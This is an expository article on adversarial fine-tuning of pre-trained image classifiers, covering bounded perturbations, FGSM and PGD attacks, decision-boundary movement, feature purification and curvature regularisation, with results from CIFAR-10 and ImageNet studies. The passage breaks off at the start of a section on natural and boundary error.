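# Adversarial fine-tuning of a clean pre-trained classifier

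## Clean accuracy, bounded perturbations and robust accuracy

Adversarial fine-tuning takes a neural network that already classifies ordinary pictures well and trains it further on adversarial examples, which are pictures that an algorithm has altered very slightly to cause mistakes. The aim is to make the classifier robust, meaning that it still labels pictures correctly after such changes. An ordinarily trained classifier can label 95 of every 100 new photographs correctly, yet each of those 95 can be altered, often too slightly for a person to see, so that the classifier labels it wrongly. Robustness usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, and much of the work on fine-tuning concerns the size of that loss.

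Three collections of labelled photographs supply most of the evidence. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour images, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but in 100 classes. ImageNet, in its usual version, has about 1.3 million larger training photographs in 1,000 classes. (Some of the early work also used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is much easier than any of these.)

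### What a classifier computes

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point x in a 3,072-dimensional input space. The classifier f maps x to one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function rescales the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y). This loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label y.

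The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest logits tie, so that an arbitrarily small push switches the answer. The margin of a correctly classified image is its distance to the nearest such point. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, defined essentially this quantity as the length of the shortest perturbation r that changes the label:

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ such that the answer at x + r differs from the answer at x

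For a linear classifier with two classes, f(x) = w·x + b, the margin is |f(x)| / ‖w‖. Multiplying w and b by ten makes every score ten times larger and moves the softmax probabilities towards 0 and 1, but leaves the boundary, and therefore the margin, unchanged. High confidence is therefore poor evidence of a large margin. Deep networks have no such formula, so the DeepFool algorithm estimates the margin by replacing the network with a linear approximation, stepping to that approximation's boundary, and repeating until the label changes.

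### Bounded perturbations

Robustness is only meaningful if the attacker's changes are limited, because any classifier will change its answer if an attacker can replace a picture of a frog with one of a truck. The perturbation set is the set of allowed changes δ. Most work allows every δ of size at most ε in some norm.

The most common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest change to any single value. Pixel values are normally whole numbers from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values can change at once, independently of one another. The allowed images form a small cube around the original, called the ℓ∞ ball. On ImageNet, the usual limit is 4/255.

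The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so its ball is round. The standard radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Within that radius, an attacker can change a single value by 127 of its 255 steps, or every value in the image by a little over 2 steps. The corners of the ℓ∞ cube at 8/255 lie about 1.74 from the centre in ℓ2 distance, so the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 is much tighter in directions that change every pixel.

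Both sets rest on the assumption that no allowed change alters what the picture shows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses radii for which this should hold, and describes robustness to small ℓp changes as necessary but not sufficient. A slight rotation, for instance, changes many pixel values by far more than 8 steps, so it falls outside the set, though it would not confuse a person.

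### Why 95% can go with 0%

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation in the set, so an image counts as a failure if even one perturbation causes an error. An image counts toward clean accuracy if it lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, and toward robust accuracy only if it is also more than ε from the boundary, measured in the norm that bounds the perturbations.

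A classifier can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues list a WideResNet-28-10 (a standard convolutional network) that reached 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy is 0.0%, both in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 and in the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 has 76.52% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 0.0% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 4/255. This can happen because ordinary training lowers the loss at the training images, and its objective doesn't include the points around them.

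That explains why the margins need not be large, but not why they are so small that every test image can be attacked successfully. Random noise of the same size is mostly harmless. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which gave adversarial examples their name, found such noise far less damaging than the perturbations its search produced. The directions that change the classifier's prediction are therefore rare, but almost every image has some.

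*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why small perturbations can have large effects. Suppose a linear score w·x has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every move raises the score, and the total shift is εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, that is about 96m. If the directions are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is about εm√n, or 1.7m, when the weights are all of similar size. The aligned change therefore shifts the score about 55 times as much as the random one under the same per-pixel limit, and this ratio grows with the number of pixels.

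It is less clear how far this carries over to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave almost linearly near an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption on networks whose output is made of joined linear pieces. The original image and its adversarial version did not lie on the same piece, and the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. The strict form of the linear explanation is therefore wrong. Thousands of tiny changes probably still add up when they are aligned, since this only requires the loss to keep rising along the path. But the gradient at the original image is then an unreliable guide to the worst point in the perturbation set, which matters a great deal for training.

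### Training on the worst case

If ordinary training ignores the neighbourhood of each image, the obvious remedy is to put the neighbourhood into the objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the perturbation set and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the perturbation in S that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower this worst-case loss. Ordinary training is the special case where S contains only the zero perturbation.

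The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, approximates the inner maximum in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel value, which is positive if raising that value would raise the loss and negative if it would lower it. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves each value by the full ε in that direction. With ε at 8 steps, a value of 120 becomes 128 or 112. This is exactly the worst allowed change for a linear two-class classifier, but only an estimate for a deep network, based on the slope at the starting point.

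Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and looks at the slope again before each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π is the projection, which moves any point that has left the perturbation set back to the nearest point inside it. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the ball and took 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8. Suppose the original value is 120 and the random start has put it at 125. If the gradient entry is positive, the value goes to 127. If it is positive again, the value goes to 129, which is outside the range of 112 to 128, and the projection returns it to 128. If the entry then turns negative, the next step takes the value to 126. FGSM has no way to make that last correction. (Despite the word "descent", the attack climbs the loss.)

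The outer step is ordinary training on the attack's altered image with the original label. Danskin's theorem says that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Its conditions do not hold for real networks, which are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The evidence that the procedure works anyway is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The adversarial loss also fell steadily during training. An isolated and much worse point could still exist, but gradient-based searches seem unlikely to find it.

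Robustness depended heavily on the attack used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM losses, which cut the error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST. Training on random noise of the same size left that error at 86% or more. But the test used the same one-step attack as the adversarial training. When Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images with a large ε, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD.

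Their PGD-trained network for CIFAR-10 did much better under attack but was less accurate on clean images. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. Croce and colleagues later listed the same model at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Computing exact robust accuracy is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers attack the model and count the inputs it still classifies correctly. Any robust accuracy published this way is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack could lower.

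Results have improved a good deal since 2017. The leading CIFAR-10 entry on the RobustBench leaderboard, a 2024 model trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. Adversarial training still reduces clean accuracy, but by less than it used to. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained models with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related architecture and found an average loss in clean accuracy of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. With exact architecture matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points.

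### Early fine-tuning of trained networks

Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial images into training in 2013, but generating each image took too long for this to be practical. The 2016 DeepFool paper includes an early example of adversarial fine-tuning. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained four already trained networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, for five extra epochs (passes through the training data) at half the learning rate, using only perturbed images. They did this once with DeepFool's minimal perturbations and once with FGSM's. Each network was trained on the same perturbed images in all five epochs, whereas later methods compute new perturbations against the current weights at every step.

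With DeepFool images, the average margin grew by about 50% on MNIST and by about 40% for one of the CIFAR-10 networks, a design called Network in Network. FGSM images could make the margin smaller. The test errors on unaltered images after fine-tuning show a similar split:

| Network | Unaltered images | DeepFool images | FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
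| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues blamed the size of the FGSM perturbations, which they had set large enough to fool the network on 90% of images. To test this, they doubled and tripled the length of DeepFool's own perturbations, and the fine-tuned network became less robust. On MNIST, a change that large can actually turn one digit into another, and when that happens the network trains on a wrong label.

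In the DeepFool column, small outward shifts of the decision boundary came with little loss of clean accuracy. A 40% gain takes the Network in Network's average margin only from 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 norm to roughly 3.2%, and the experiment did not measure robust accuracy at a fixed ε, so these results do not show that robustness in general comes without a loss of clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues sought a much stronger guarantee and lost about 8 points of clean accuracy.

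### Two situations that share a name

People now use "adversarial fine-tuning" for two different jobs. In one, the clean classifier already does the task, and the aim is to make it robust while keeping its classes and output layer. *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong, 2020) gives a recipe for this job. The loss in clean accuracy is then simply the clean accuracy before fine-tuning minus the clean accuracy after.

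In other cases the task is new. For example, someone might want to turn a network pre-trained on a large collection such as ImageNet into a robust classifier for a few thousand medical scans. They keep the pre-trained backbone and replace its output layer with one that has the right number of classes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) writes the result as f(x) = h(g(x)), where g is the backbone and h is a new linear layer followed by a softmax. Adversarial training can then update all the weights, which is full fine-tuning, or only those of h, which is linear probing. The original network has no clean accuracy on the new task, so fairly measuring how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy requires a second model with the same backbone, fine-tuned on the same data without any attack.

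In both situations, the starting weights may come from ordinary training (a clean start) or from earlier adversarial training (a robust start). The difference is easy to miss because a paper may call a backbone "pre-trained" in either case. Of the 40 backbones in the 2025 guide, five had adversarial pre-training.

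## How adversarial fine-tuning moves the decision boundary

The decision boundary of a clean pre-trained classifier already separates the classes but passes too close to almost every image, so adversarial fine-tuning has to push it away from the images. Researchers can only sample this movement in a deep network, but they can follow it completely in a linear classifier with two inputs. This simpler case shows how a boundary becomes robust and how training can push it too far.

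### A linear example

Let the label y be +1 or −1, with both classes equally common. In 90% of the data, the majority, the inputs (x₁, x₂) are y(1, 0.1), which is (1, 0.1) when y = +1 and (−1, −0.1) when y = −1. In the other 10%, the minority, they are y(−0.5, 0.1). x₁ is always larger in magnitude than x₂ but has the wrong sign in the minority, while x₂ always has the same sign as y. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and an attacker may change each input by up to ε = 0.2.

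As in the earlier linear model, the worst perturbation pushes every input against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score y(w·x) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + |w₂|. The label changes once the score reaches zero, so the margin in the ℓ∞ norm is

margin = y(w·x) / ‖w‖₁

A negative value means the point is already on the wrong side. In the table, the adversarial loss is the average two-class cross-entropy, log(1 + e^(−score)), at the worst allowed perturbation.

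| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Majority margin | Minority margin | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 0.19 | 0.04 | 100% | 0% | 0.85 |
| (1, 6) | 0.23 | 0.01 | 100% | 90% | 0.69 |
| (1, 1) | 0.55 | −0.20 | 90% | 90% | 0.48 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | −0.50 | 90% | 90% | 0.44 |

Ordinary training favours a large w₂ because each unit adds 0.1 to the clean score of every point, and the minority points are classified correctly only when w₂ is above 5. At (1, 9), the classifier makes no mistakes on clean data, but even the majority margin is just under 0.2. Lowering w₂ to any value between 5 and 8, such as 6, makes the majority robust and keeps the minority on the correct side of the boundary.

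Adversarial training continues past that point. With w₁ fixed at 1, the score under the worst perturbation is 0.8 − 0.1w₂ for the majority and −0.7 − 0.1w₂ for the minority. Both rise as w₂ shrinks, so the adversarial loss keeps falling until w₂ reaches zero. x₂ carries a signal of only 0.1 and the attacker can change it by 0.2, so under attack it always points to the wrong class, and a linear classifier does best by ignoring it. Once w₂ drops below 5, clean accuracy falls by 10 points and robust accuracy does not improve. The majority margin ends up at five times ε, which is larger than robustness requires. Adversarially trained deep networks also show this excess.

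A curved or broken boundary can make both groups robust, although no straight one can. Along x₁, the points sit at −1 (class −1), −0.5 (class +1), 0.5 (class −1) and 1 (class +1). A rule using x₁ alone that switches class at −0.75, 0 and 0.75 keeps every point at least 0.25 from the boundary, which gives 100% clean and 100% robust accuracy. The linear classifier lost those 10 points because its boundary had to be straight. However, *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves that some data do force a choice between clean and robust accuracy.

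The example also resembles the way ordinary training creates small margins. As w₂ grows from 0 to 9, the boundary moves past the minority points to correct them, and the majority margin shrinks from 1.00 to 0.19. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, saw something similar in small neural networks. They used DeepFool to estimate the average distance from images to the boundary after every epoch. In a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, the distance rose sharply after the first epoch and then shrank, even while the test error was still falling. They suggest that the cross-entropy loss pulls the boundary towards misclassified images to correct them, and that images which have only just changed sides are still close to it. This doesn't fully explain why correctly classified images in general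 also ended up closer to the boundary. When they replaced half of each batch with PGD images, the average distance stayed much higher, although the boundary still moved closer to the misclassified images.

### The speed of the boundary at one image

An average can hide a lot, because the boundary may move away from some images and towards others in the same step. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, derived a formula for the movement relative to a single image. Let φ(x, θ) be the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. It is positive where the classifier is right and zero on the boundary. Let x̂ be the boundary point nearest to the image x. The speed is the rate at which the margin of x grows:

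speed = [ ∇θ φ(x̂, θ) · θ′ ] / ‖∇ₓ φ(x̂, θ)‖_q

Here θ′ is the rate of change of the weights during training, which for gradient descent is minus the gradient of the loss. The numerator is the rate at which training raises φ at the nearest boundary point, x̂. If it is positive, x̂ goes from a tie to the correct class, so the boundary moves out beyond it. If it is negative, the boundary moves closer.

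The denominator measures how steeply φ changes with the input at x̂. The steeper φ is, the less the boundary has to move to reach a new tie. If the margin is measured in the ℓp norm, the denominator uses the ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For ℓ∞ margins, q is 1, which is why ‖w‖₁ appeared in the linear example.

That example gives a check of the formula. The weights start at (1, 9), and w₂ falls by one unit per unit of time. The boundary point nearest to the majority point (1, 0.1) is (0.81, −0.09). The numerator there is 0.09 and the denominator is 10, so the boundary moves away at a speed of 0.009. For the minority point (−0.5, 0.1), the nearest boundary point is (−0.54, 0.06). The numerator there is −0.06, so the boundary approaches at a speed of 0.006.

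This update lowers the adversarial loss on both points. The worst-case score equals ‖w‖₁ × (margin − ε), which is negative for any point whose margin is below ε. Shrinking the weights can bring a negative score closer to zero even if the margin shrinks too, so a falling adversarial loss on an image doesn't prove that the boundary is moving away from it.

Xu and colleagues measured the speeds in a ResNet-18 image classifier that they had partly trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, reaching 85% clean and 0% robust accuracy. They ran one step of adversarial training on a single batch, using 10-step PGD at ε = 8/255, and computed the margin and speed for every correctly classified image in the batch. For 28.8% of the images with margins below 8/255, the boundary moved closer, even though the update was computed from a batch that included them. The figure was almost the same, 29.4%, for a second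 network that already had some adversarial training and 42% robust accuracy.

(They had replaced the usual batch normalisation layers with group normalisation. Batch normalisation computes its statistics differently in training and in testing, so a network that uses it has two different decision boundaries.)

This result covers one update on one batch, so it doesn't give the share of images that lose margin over a whole run. Most margins clearly grow by the end, since robust accuracy could not otherwise rise from zero. The formula also follows a single nearby boundary point, found by an attack, and a different point can become the nearest as the weights change. Still, if more than a quarter of the vulnerable images lose margin at a typical step, later steps have to restore it.

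### Training on the margin itself

The remedy that Xu and colleagues proposed, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), puts the margin directly into the objective. Its loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on clean images plus λ times the average of a cost h(R), where R is an image's margin:

h(R) = (1/α) · exp(−αR) if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise

The loss falls as the margin grows, and it falls fastest where the margin is small. Reducing a vulnerable image's margin therefore raises the total loss more than reducing a safer image's margin by the same amount, so an update that lowers the total is less likely to shrink the smallest margins. Once an image's margin exceeds r₀, the image adds nothing to the total, so pushing the boundary further away from it does not keep lowering the loss as it did in the linear example.

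Gradient descent on this loss needs the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights, and the speed formula supplies it. The expensive part is finding x̂. The nearest boundary may lie between the correct class and any of the others, so an exact search has to check every class at each step. DyART replaces the highest competing logit with a smooth maximum over all the competing logits:

(1/β) · log Σ exp(β · logit), summed over the wrong classes

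This quantity is never lower than the true maximum, so the "soft" boundary is never further from the image than the real one. Increasing the soft margin therefore raises a lower bound on the real margin, and the gap between the two margins shrinks as β grows. With the soft boundary, each search step takes the same amount of computation whatever the number of classes. The soft margin exists only for images where the correct class's score exceeds the others by at least a small amount, so DyART always begins with ten epochs on clean images, in effect a short clean pre-training.

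On the same clean ResNet-18 and the same batch, one step of adversarial training moved the boundary towards 29.2% of the images with margins below 4/255, compared with 15.3% for one step of DyART. After 200 epochs of training a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, DyART reached 85.55% clean accuracy and 54.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, against 85.65% and 53.20% for standard adversarial training. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, DyART gained 1.6 points in both clean and robust accuracy. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that can be adjusted to favour clean or robust accuracy, did slightly better than DyART at the larger radii of 12/255 and 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

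Roughly halving the conflicting movement in one step came with a gain of only about 1.5 points in final robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the conflict is probably not the main limit on robustness. The settings may also matter. With α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, the values used for CIFAR-10, the penalty is only about 1.2 times as steep at a margin of zero as at the cut-off, so it gives the smallest margins only mild priority.

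### Feature purification

The speed formula describes where the boundary goes, but not which changes inside the network move it. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) offers an explanation, proved for a small network on artificial data. In that setting, adversarial training keeps the features that clean training found and removes a small contaminated part of each.

They assume that each input has the form

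x = Mz + ξ

The columns of M are d basic features at right angles to one another. The vector z gives the amount of each feature in the input, and ξ is noise. The important assumption is that z is sparse, with only about k of its d entries non-zero. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z, where the weights w* are similar in size. Allen-Zhu and Li state their main results for k = d^0.36. With d = 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, each input would contain about 28 features.

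They train a network with one hidden layer on this data. After clean training, a typical useful neuron has the weights

wᵢ ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) · Σ w*ⱼ′ Mⱼ′, summed over all other features j′

again up to constant factors. The neuron has mostly learned the single feature Mⱼ, but it has also picked up a trace of every other feature, about 0.003 of each with these numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li call this trace a dense mixture.

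The mixture is nearly harmless on clean data because an input contains only 28 of the mixture's 10,000 features and so barely activates it. An attacker can add a tiny amount of all 10,000 at once, each with the sign that does the most damage. Per unit of length, such a perturbation activates the mixture about √d times (here, 100 times) as strongly as a natural input does. Aligned changes have the same square-root advantage over random ones in the linear explanation of adversarial examples. The harmful direction depends on the data and not on the network's random starting weights, which would explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

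The mixture comes from gradient descent. Each step adds to the weights any direction that correlates with the label on average, and the weighted sum of all the features always correlates with it slightly. Removing this sum afterwards would barely reduce the clean loss. Even a network that starts with pure features will accumulate the mixture if clean training continues, so in this model further training on clean data would undo existing robustness.

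Allen-Zhu and Li proved that clean training in this setting leads to nearly perfect clean accuracy and nearly zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. They then analysed adversarial training that starts from the clean weights and uses a one-step ℓ2 attack. The network becomes nearly perfectly accurate against every ℓ2 perturbation up to a radius somewhat below 1/√k, not only against the one-step attack. A linear classifier on the same data fails at a far smaller radius, about 1/√d. The squared change in the weights, summed over all neurons, is a vanishing fraction of their total squared size. "Nearly" and "vanishing" refer to the limit as d grows.

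In the linear example, x₂ had much the same role as the dense mixture, since it helped on average but an attacker could overpower it. Removing x₂ lowered clean accuracy by 10 points, whereas removing the mixture barely lowers it, because the hidden neurons can detect each feature separately and block signals below a threshold, which a linear classifier cannot do.

The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the network has a single hidden layer with fixed output weights, the thresholds grow on a schedule set by hand, and the features occur independently of one another. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that natural images have much richer structure than sparsity, and that for some data, such as well-separated Gaussian clusters, clean training already gives the best possible robustness. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) removes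 the dependence on gradient descent by studying the best solutions directly, for a similar network and similar data. Many networks come close to the lowest possible clean loss, but only those in which nearly every neuron has a single feature also come close to the lowest adversarial loss. In this analysis, the clean loss of these purified networks is somewhat above the minimum, by an amount that grows with the size of the perturbation.

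Allen-Zhu and Li compared each neuron's weights before and after adversarial training in two real convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-34, trained on CIFAR-10. They measured similarity by the absolute cosine of the angle between the weights, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. For most neurons, the similarity between the clean-trained weights and those after subsequent adversarial training was high, roughly 0.8. Similarity to the random starting weights was low, about 0.2 or less. Adversarial training changed the ResNet-34 networks' clean accuracy from more than 80% to more than 65%, and raised their robust accuracy from 0% to 42%. A modest rotation of the weights can evidently accompany a large change in both accuracies.

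The procedure behind this measurement differs somewhat from ordinary fine-tuning. For the deeper layers of ResNet-34, the researchers first froze all earlier layers at adversarially trained weights and retrained only the rest, and they stopped the adversarial stage early so that neurons would not swap places. They also compared clean and random starting weights in ordinary adversarial training of the whole ResNet-34. At ℓ∞ radius 8/255, robust accuracy was 46.0% from clean weights and 45.7% from random weights, while clean accuracy was 73.7% and 71.6%. Across the four attacks they tried, starting from clean weights changed robust accuracy by at most half a percentage point and raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 2.1 points. This fits the idea that clean training already provides most of what a robust network needs.

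### The shape of the boundary before and after

Adversarial fine-tuning changes the boundary's shape as well as its distance from the image. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned a clean ResNet-18 for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 images perturbed with DeepFool. They chose fine-tuning over adversarial training from scratch because it isolates the effect of the adversarial images. In cross-sections of the input space, the boundary after fine-tuning was further from the image, flatter and more regular.

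To put numbers on this, they measured the curvature of the loss around 100 test images. Curvature here means how quickly the gradient changes as the input moves. If it is zero in every direction, the loss is locally a flat slope. In the clean network a few directions had very high curvature, and fine-tuning reduced it sharply. The effect also shows up in how well different attacks work. The table gives accuracy under each attack at ε = 4/255:

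| Attack | Clean network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

On the clean network, a one-step attack misses most of the adversarial examples that a 20-step attack can find, because the slope of the loss at the original image is a good guide only close to that image. Fine-tuning makes the network much harder to fool and narrows the gap between the two attacks to only 4 points.

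Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derived a link between curvature and distance. Suppose that the loss must rise by c before the label changes, that its gradient g has length ‖g‖, and that its largest curvature in any direction is ν. If the loss is well approximated by a quadratic function, the shortest successful ℓ2 perturbation r satisfies

‖r‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

An upper bound has the same form but uses only the component of the gradient along the most curved direction. The two bounds are equal when the gradient points exactly in that direction. In that case, with ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the boundary is at distance 1 for zero curvature (ν = 0), 0.5 for ν = 4, and 0.25 for ν = 24. Upward curvature makes the loss rise faster than it would at its initial slope, so an attacker reaches the threshold with a smaller perturbation.

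In the real network, the gradient pointed roughly in the most curved direction. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. So clean networks are vulnerable partly because their loss is nonlinear near the image. A smaller gradient also raises both bounds, but this can be misleading because gradient-based attacks may then miss perturbations that still exist.

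The curvature of the loss differs from the curvature of the decision boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) criticised earlier formulas on this point, derived one for the boundary itself, and checked it on simple surfaces. They also measured the distance to the boundary in 50 directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, by searching for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on. They tested naturally and adversarially trained versions of two architectures, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for the adversarial training.

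The naturally trained networks are vulnerable in many directions. In one pair of networks, an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 changed the naturally trained network's label for every image along each of the first ten directions. In the adversarially trained counterpart, a perturbation of the same length changed the label for about 28% of the correctly classified images along the nearest direction and about 4% along the tenth. Adversarial training had moved the boundary outwards in all ten directions. But the protection ends soon after the training radius. A perturbation of length 2 along the nearest direction changed the label for about 97% of the images.

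Between these directions the distance changed slowly and smoothly. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets or behind sharp spikes in the boundary. This matters for training because a gradient-based attack could miss an isolated pocket but easily finds a large connected region.

Adversarially trained networks had flatter boundaries. The difference was large in the directions where the boundary is close and much smaller in random directions. Adversarial training also made the mixture of wrong classes just across the boundary more varied for eight of the ten classes, including frogs, cats and deer, in the smaller architecture, a ResNet-50, but for only six in the larger one. The training method affected distance and curvature more than the architecture did.

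These comparisons are between separately trained networks, so they don't show how one clean classifier changes during fine-tuning. The curvature measurements cover only 50 images and required networks with smooth activation functions. But they agree in direction with what Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw before and after fine-tuning a single network, and they don't share the weakness of the older formulas.

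### Fine-tuning for flatness

If a flatter loss is what makes a fine-tuned network robust, then flattening the loss by other means should also work. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this with curvature regularisation (CURE), which fine-tunes a clean network on the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

ℓ(x) + γ · ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

All gradients here are with respect to the input. The penalty compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short distance h away in the direction z, and it is zero if the two are equal. The direction z is the sign of the gradient at the image, scaled to length one, chosen because the gradient tends to point where the curvature is high. Checking this one direction takes much less computation than checking all 3,072. Unlike the adversarial training objective, this one contains no loss on a perturbed image.

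Fine-tuning ran for 20 epochs, with a learning rate that fell from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ and an h that rose from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The last column shows adversarial training from scratch.

| Network and measure | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean accuracy | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
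| ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Flattening alone produced most of the robustness that adversarial training gives, and robust accuracy rose as curvature fell. This is much stronger evidence that flatness helps cause robustness than the correlation between the two. However, CURE remained 4 to 7 points behind adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may also control finer structure that a quadratic approximation misses, or that their settings were not the best ones.

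CURE lowered clean accuracy by 13.7 points for the ResNet-18 and 11.5 points for the WideResNet. Compared with adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 1.8 points higher for the ResNet-18 and 4.2 points lower for the WideResNet. Its practical advantage was speed, because the penalty requires two backward passes per batch, while a strong attack requires around ten.

A penalty on gradients may only hide the gradient from the attacker. In tests for this, attacks with 40 and 100 steps of PGD lowered the CURE WideResNet's robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. An attack that uses no gradients was less successful than PGD, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. Both results suggest that the robustness is real. However, the tests predate AutoAttack, which lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to nearly 2 points below its 20-step PGD figure, so the CURE figures may also be a little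 high.

Later work has tried to use low curvature to guarantee robustness. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives an upper limit on a whole network's curvature from limits on its layers. This gives a certified radius, the distance within which no perturbation can change the label. Training can then enlarge the certified radii of correctly classified images by minimising a loss such as e^(−radius), which is decreasing and convex like DyART's loss on the margin. Penalising the curvature limit directly takes less compute.

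## Why robustness usually costs accuracy, and when it need not

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on photographs, by anything from almost nothing to more than 15 points. Researchers have proposed four causes, which differ in how much of the loss is avoidable. First, ordinary classifiers may get part of their accuracy from patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily reverse. If nothing else in the image carries the same information, no network or amount of data can avoid the loss. Second, the network may be too simple to represent a boundary that is both accurate and robust. Third, the training set may be too small to show where that boundary lies. Fourth, training may stop at a worse classifier than the network and data allow. Larger networks, more data or better training could remove the last three causes.

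### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Three of the CIFAR-10 networks from earlier divide up like this at ε = 8/255:

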